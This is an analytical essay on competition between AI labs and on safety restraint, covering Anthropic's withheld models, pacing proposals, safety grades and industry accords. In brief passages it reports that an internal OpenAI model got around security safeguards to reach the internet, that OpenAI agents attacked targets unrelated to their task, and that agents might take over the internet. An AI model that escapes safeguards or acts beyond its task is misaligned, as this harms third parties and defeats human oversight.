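Moonshot, a follower, accepted a less capable model rather than a delay. The Next Web reported that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The removal mattered more than it would for a closed model because Moonshot later published the model's weights. Anyone who removed the model's refusals would still have to teach it the missing material.

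This is a limited counterexample to the idea that labs that are behind always skimp on safety. It is limited because the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33 percent, Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement on that test, and most customers don't buy a model for its ability to attack computers.

### How to compare safety effort

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades companies on a common scale in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. These were the overall grades in the index's two editions from the second half of 2025.

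| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

The three labs that led on capability also had the best safety grades, as one would expect if labs that are behind take more risks. But the pattern could also arise because leading labs get more attention from governments and journalists, or because they can afford larger safety teams. Money can't be the whole explanation, since Meta is far richer than Anthropic and scored much lower.

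No company's grade fell between the two editions, even though labs were releasing models more often. This is only weak evidence against a rapid race to the bottom in late 2025, because the experts rely heavily on what companies disclose, and a lab can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had. The index also can't show how a lab responded to any one release, because there are only two editions, about five months apart, with many releases in between.

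Staff numbers can be even more misleading. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported on 17 August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had worked on extreme risks, and divided the work among other units. The next day, OpenAI described its training pause and the heavy cost of its new monitoring. A count of Preparedness staff would have fallen to zero in the same week that the company announced some of its most expensive safety measures. Breaking up the team could still do harm if nobody is left with the authority to object to a launch, but you couldn't tell that from a headcount either.

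A lab's safety effort is hard to judge from the computing power it uses for safety, because that amount can rise when the lab runs more models. If OpenAI doubles the amount of work it monitors, monitoring takes roughly twice as much computing power, even if OpenAI watches each model no more closely. A lab could also make its monitoring more efficient and use less computing power without any loss of safety.

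Published safety reports have become much longer. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models in May 2025 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about six pages. The difference between the companies partly reflects how much each was willing to disclose. But a more capable model also has more dangerous abilities to test, so a longer report doesn't necessarily mean the lab was more careful.

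Outside testing has expanded too, and labs can less easily exaggerate it because someone else does the work. But OpenAI promises outside evaluations only when it thinks a launch warrants them and suitable testers are available. A tester with three days and an early version may find much less than one with a month and the finished model, though both would appear in the safety report as outside testing.

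A more useful record would show what the tests changed. For each model, a lab could publish the planned launch date, when each test began and ended, the problems testers found, and what the lab did about them. If a rival's release led the lab to launch early, readers could see whether it had dropped a test or only finished it sooner. GPT-6.1 Astra is informative because part of that record became public, namely the planned launch month, a failed test and the decision not to launch.

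## What rivals did when a leader held back

If releases speed rivals up, withholding a strong model should slow them down. Anthropic has held back a model twice, an early Claude in 2022 and Mythos Preview in 2026. In November 2026 it also postponed training its next model. Rivals could respond only to restraint they knew about, and in 2022 they mostly didn't know.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

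Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022, according to a June 2026 Reuters investigation that Inside Retail republished. It didn't release Claude until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported, Amodei said Anthropic had waited because it feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result.

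Reuters gives a slightly different reason, that Anthropic held Claude back to do safety research. The two reasons are compatible, but both come from Anthropic, and Amodei gave his account long afterwards. Anthropic was also a young company and might have struggled to run a popular chatbot. ChatGPT often broke down in its first two months and probably cost OpenAI millions of dollars a week, according to the New York Times article in Khaleej Times. Anthropic was reportedly still trying to raise $300 million at the time.

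Anthropic's sacrifice also looks larger now than it did in 2022. Anthropic knew it was giving up an early launch, but it could hardly have known that a chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer product in history. Some OpenAI employees expected ChatGPT to bore people, and Meta's chatbot had just flopped.

### A rumour and a two-week deadline

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with some chatbots that let people try it. Four people told Reuters that company officials had considered March 2023 for a chat-based assistant. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

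The New York Times article, written about two months after the launch, describes the same plan and the same sudden change. It says executives feared that unnamed rivals might upstage them, and that they wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. The journalist Karen Hao, in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, also attributes the rush to rumours about Anthropic, but reports that no Anthropic release was imminent. This fits Amodei's account, in which Anthropic had already decided to wait.

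The Reuters sources spoke more than three years later, when Anthropic had become OpenAI's main rival, so they may overstate Anthropic's part in the decision. Still, the accounts agree on the main points and, unlike most stories of labs rushing, they describe an earlier plan. The March target was realistic, since GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT therefore launched about three and a half months early, while GPT-5.2 launched at most three weeks early in response to Gemini 3.

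No release caused this. OpenAI had learned that Anthropic had a chatbot, but apparently not that Anthropic had chosen to keep it private. A rival's finished but unreleased model can alarm a lab at least as much as a released one, because the lab still has time to launch first.

Amodei's estimate that the world gained a few months could still be right. Suppose Anthropic could have launched Claude at the beginning of August 2022 and set off the same boom that ChatGPT did. By waiting, it delayed the boom by four months. Without the rumour, the delay would have lasted until March, or about seven and a half months, so the leak cost nearly half of the possible gain. (Claude might also have attracted little attention in August, in which case waiting gained less.)

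Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner interpret Anthropic's delay as a costly signal in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A costly signal is credible because the sender loses something by sending it. Anthropic gave up early revenue, which a company only pretending to care about safety would be less likely to do. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising OpenAI's competitor.

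The argument explains why people might trust Anthropic afterwards better than it explains how the delay could have restrained OpenAI, since a signal can't influence a rival that doesn't see it. If Anthropic had announced in the summer of 2022 that it had a chatbot and would not release it for a year, Altman would have had less reason to hurry. But he would also have learned for certain that the chatbot existed, and he might not have believed the promise. Anthropic's restraint was also conditional. Amodei said that Anthropic felt free to release its own model once another company had started the race.

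### Mythos Preview

Anthropic was much more open about Mythos Preview, announcing the model and its test scores on 7 April 2026. It gave access to organizations that build or defend important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before other models with similar hacking ability became available. Anthropic named Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, and said that more than 40 other organizations would get access. Google develops competing models, so Anthropic offered at least one rival access, though for security work.

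Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking ability. It was also short of computing power that spring and might have had trouble serving a large new model to everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only |
| 8 April | Meta releases Muse Spark |
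| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security professionals |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly, after a delay at the government's request |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |

No rival is publicly known to have held back a general-purpose model to match Anthropic's restraint. Meta and OpenAI must have built Muse Spark and GPT-5.5 before the announcement. GPT-5.4-Cyber looks most like a response. It was an existing model modified to refuse fewer security requests, and it came out a week after Mythos Preview. OpenAI had started its access programme for security professionals in February, so it didn't get the idea of restricted access from Anthropic, but it may have hurried to offer those professionals a new model.

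Anthropic's Mythos Preview could have slowed OpenAI indirectly. Officials who had just learned how well the model could hack would have had more reason to ask for a staggered release of GPT-5.6. That would be the government's response rather than a rival's, and the connection is only a guess.

Followers don't seem to have fallen further behind while Anthropic withheld its best model. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed by less on hacking in July than in 2025. This is some evidence that followers don't depend on copying released models, but Anthropic withheld models of this class from the public for only nine weeks, less time than a typical training run, and followers could still learn from its older models.

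Moonshot also had more warning than the date of Fable 5 suggests. Kimi K3 came out exactly 100 days after Anthropic published the scores for Mythos Preview. If training takes about three months, Moonshot had just enough time to train Kimi K3 after seeing those scores, although it had probably planned the model earlier.

The restriction didn't slow Anthropic's own development either, since its staff could use the model throughout. It therefore gave rivals no reason to worry less about Anthropic's pace.

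### Proposals to slow development itself

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about slowing development rather than releases. They warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. They also warned that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and founders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Amodei.

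They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask any lab to slow down immediately. John Schulman, who was working on a chat interface at OpenAI before the rush of November 2022, wanted labs to start designing these methods without waiting for the government.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

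Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Amodei said the second would need government help because some forms of coordination were legally difficult, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

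Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two would now be much more useful.

Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Neither reply included a date or a limit. The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development*, noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go, and within days *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) described disagreement in the industry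 over a coordinated slowdown.

### Two agreements without a speed limit

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised four layers of safety controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the agreement was voluntary but "morally binding" and left room for later legislation.

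Gan points out that the Accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Audits could still make a later agreement on speed easier, because rivals could more easily check whether a lab was keeping to it.

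The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A lab could keep the promises in both agreements without delaying a model.

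### What changed in the schedules

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of the main training of its next models from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse detection, which had delayed some launches. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

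| Date in 2026 | What people said | What changed in a lab's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1,386 employees ask for ways to pace development | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress; Altman and Musk agree | Nothing announced in the exchange |
| September | OpenAI reports problems with its own models | OpenAI delays training and drops the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Nothing |
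| 9 November | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | Nothing |
| 30 November | Amodei asks Congress for a speed limit | Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks and pauses general releases |
| 30 November | Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on superintelligence | No new delay reported |

OpenAI's delays don't look like responses to Anthropic's restraint. The company had already paused some training in August, before Amodei's first essay. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models got around security safeguards to reach the internet. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests. Amodei, by contrast, said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused Anthropic's delay. Both companies agreed on the need to slow down, but both released new models between his two essays.

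Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would have given up nearly half of its lead. By Gan's formula, finishing six weeks later would cut a lab's odds of beating any one rival by about 10 percent.

Anthropic's safety policy probably didn't force it to wait. According to Constantin, Anthropic had recently said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the policy's threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had already reached that conclusion from METR's report. But with rivals only a few months behind, Anthropic could argue that the policy's clear-lead clause didn't apply, so the delay seems to be more than it had promised.

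As a smaller measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

A lab loses much less time than it waits, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model made research 25 percent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would lose the lab 2.8 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lose it 12 to 18 days. The loss is larger when the new model is a bigger improvement, which is also when the wait matters most.

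Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85.

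It is too early to see whether rivals will follow Anthropic. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a jump in Gemini's abilities, which doesn't suggest that it was preparing to slow down. Altman and Brockman published their statement hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and that competition drives progress. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for voicing concern about a problem he is in a position to address.

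### Who gains from a slowdown

A leader that calls for everyone to slow down may be protecting its position. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. When he published an earlier essay on AI's risks in January, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a newsletter piece by saanyaojha, rejected the familiar charge that he was using public fear to slow competitors. Trump was harsher about the September warnings, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

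A common speed limit would help the leader. Suppose one lab is three months of full-speed work ahead of a rival, and a new rule makes both work at half speed. The rival would then need six months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead would last twice as long. Outside evaluations and audits would also burden a small company more than a large one. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give labs more time without losing their commercial advantage, and critics could treat that as an admission that it protects the leaders.

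This explains a call for common rules better than it explains Anthropic's own delay, which gives rivals time to catch up. It also doesn't explain why the employees' statement was signed by people at labs that were behind, such as Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who had little to gain from keeping the labs in the same order. Even if Amodei's warnings serve Anthropic's interests, they could still be correct.

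Shares in Anthropic, which had listed earlier in November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading can have many causes, so the rise is little indication of how much the delay will cost the company. But it gave other chief executives no reason to think that shareholders would punish them for a similar delay.

### The race to the top

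Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's restraint as they have copied its other practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he uses "race to the top" to mean showing that careful practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff or customers.

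He says that when a job candidate cites a responsible practice as a reason to join Anthropic, he asks the candidate to tell the companies that lost out. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, because researchers are scarce and labs pay a great deal for them. But it is Amodei's own account, and "much more interested" could mean anything from a meeting to a new policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who likes the idea, points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may mention X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so other companies may get a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

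The best-documented case of rivals following a leader is still the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. Embedded evaluators may be another. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September 2026, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord, signed 17 days later, recommended similar steps across the industry. But rivals had already let METR study their internal models that spring, and the attack on Hugging Face had given every lab and the government a reason to want more scrutiny.

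Rivals have been more willing to publish policies and admit evaluators than to delay releases. OpenAI hurried when Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022, and no rival visibly waited when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause, partly because competitors hadn't slowed down. Practices that barely slow a lab down can spread through competition, but a lab that copies a delay may lose its place to one that doesn't.

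### The other race

Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz starts from this admission and argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, encourages rivals to join both races. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify this, especially since a lab can set an example from second place.

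Suppose that Anthropic's example reduces the industry's risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 16 percent if Anthropic is in first place, and to 18 percent if it is in second, and that each extra year of safety research would cut the remaining risk by a quarter. If Anthropic's leadership brings dangerous models a year closer, the industry would be safer with Anthropic in second place, because the extra year of research would reduce the risk from 18 percent to 13.5 percent, which is lower than 16. If its leadership speeds up the field by less than about five months, first place is safer.

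Nobody has measured whether a release speeds up rival labs or reduces their safety effort, but there is good evidence that leaders influence what rivals work on. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its competing product, Codex. These accounts show that labs changed their research and product priorities, but they don't cover launch dates or show that the labs developed faster overall.

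The history of Anthropic's safety policy also supports Mowshowitz's point about second place. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind did copy the policy, they copied it from a lab that was well behind OpenAI when it published it. According to Reuters, Anthropic took about three years to catch up.
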